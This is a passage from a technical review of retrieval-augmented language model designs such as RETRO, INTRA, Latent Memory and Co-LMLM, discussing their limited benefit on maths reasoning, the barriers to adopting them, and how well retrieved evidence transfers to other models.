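Retrieval hardly helped with the maths problems in GSM8K. The searches returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, with an occasional useful fact such as the number of pints in a gallon. The researchers then added the correct answer to the search query, to imitate a much better retriever, and still saw little change. Most of these problems already state the necessary facts and require only calculation. Models this small solve few of them with or without retrieval, so the results don't show whether a stronger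 model could learn a method from a retrieved example.

### What stands in the way of adoption

RETRO needs new layers, INTRA reads query vectors from inside the decoder, and Latent Memory inserts vectors where words would normally go. None of this is possible through an API, so these designs work only with open-weight models and can be developed only by groups able to train them. The amount of training varies widely. INTRA's longest stage took about 2,000 GPU-hours, whereas Co-LMLM must be pretrained from scratch on an annotated corpus.

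The formats are also restrictive. INTRA works only with models that have a separate encoder, and Hoffer and colleagues note that open models of this type are scarcer and weaker than the usual kind. As with a kNN-LM, replacing the model means processing the collection again. Fine-tuning the same model can also be a problem, and Feldman and colleagues list adapting Co-LMLM's database afterward as an open question.

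For reasoning, the benefits don't yet outweigh these drawbacks. RETRO and Co-LMLM mainly improve the prediction and recall of facts, Latent Memory shortens prompts, and INTRA finds more of the evidence. Finding more evidence would help most with multi-hop questions, but the model that reads it doesn't have to be fused. Hoffer and colleagues also gave the passages INTRA selected to ordinary models, and compared each model's accuracy with these passages, random passages and complete evidence. On average, INTRA's passages recovered 60.2% of the difference in accuracy between random passages and complete evidence for INTRA's own decoder, and 58.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, which had no part in the search.
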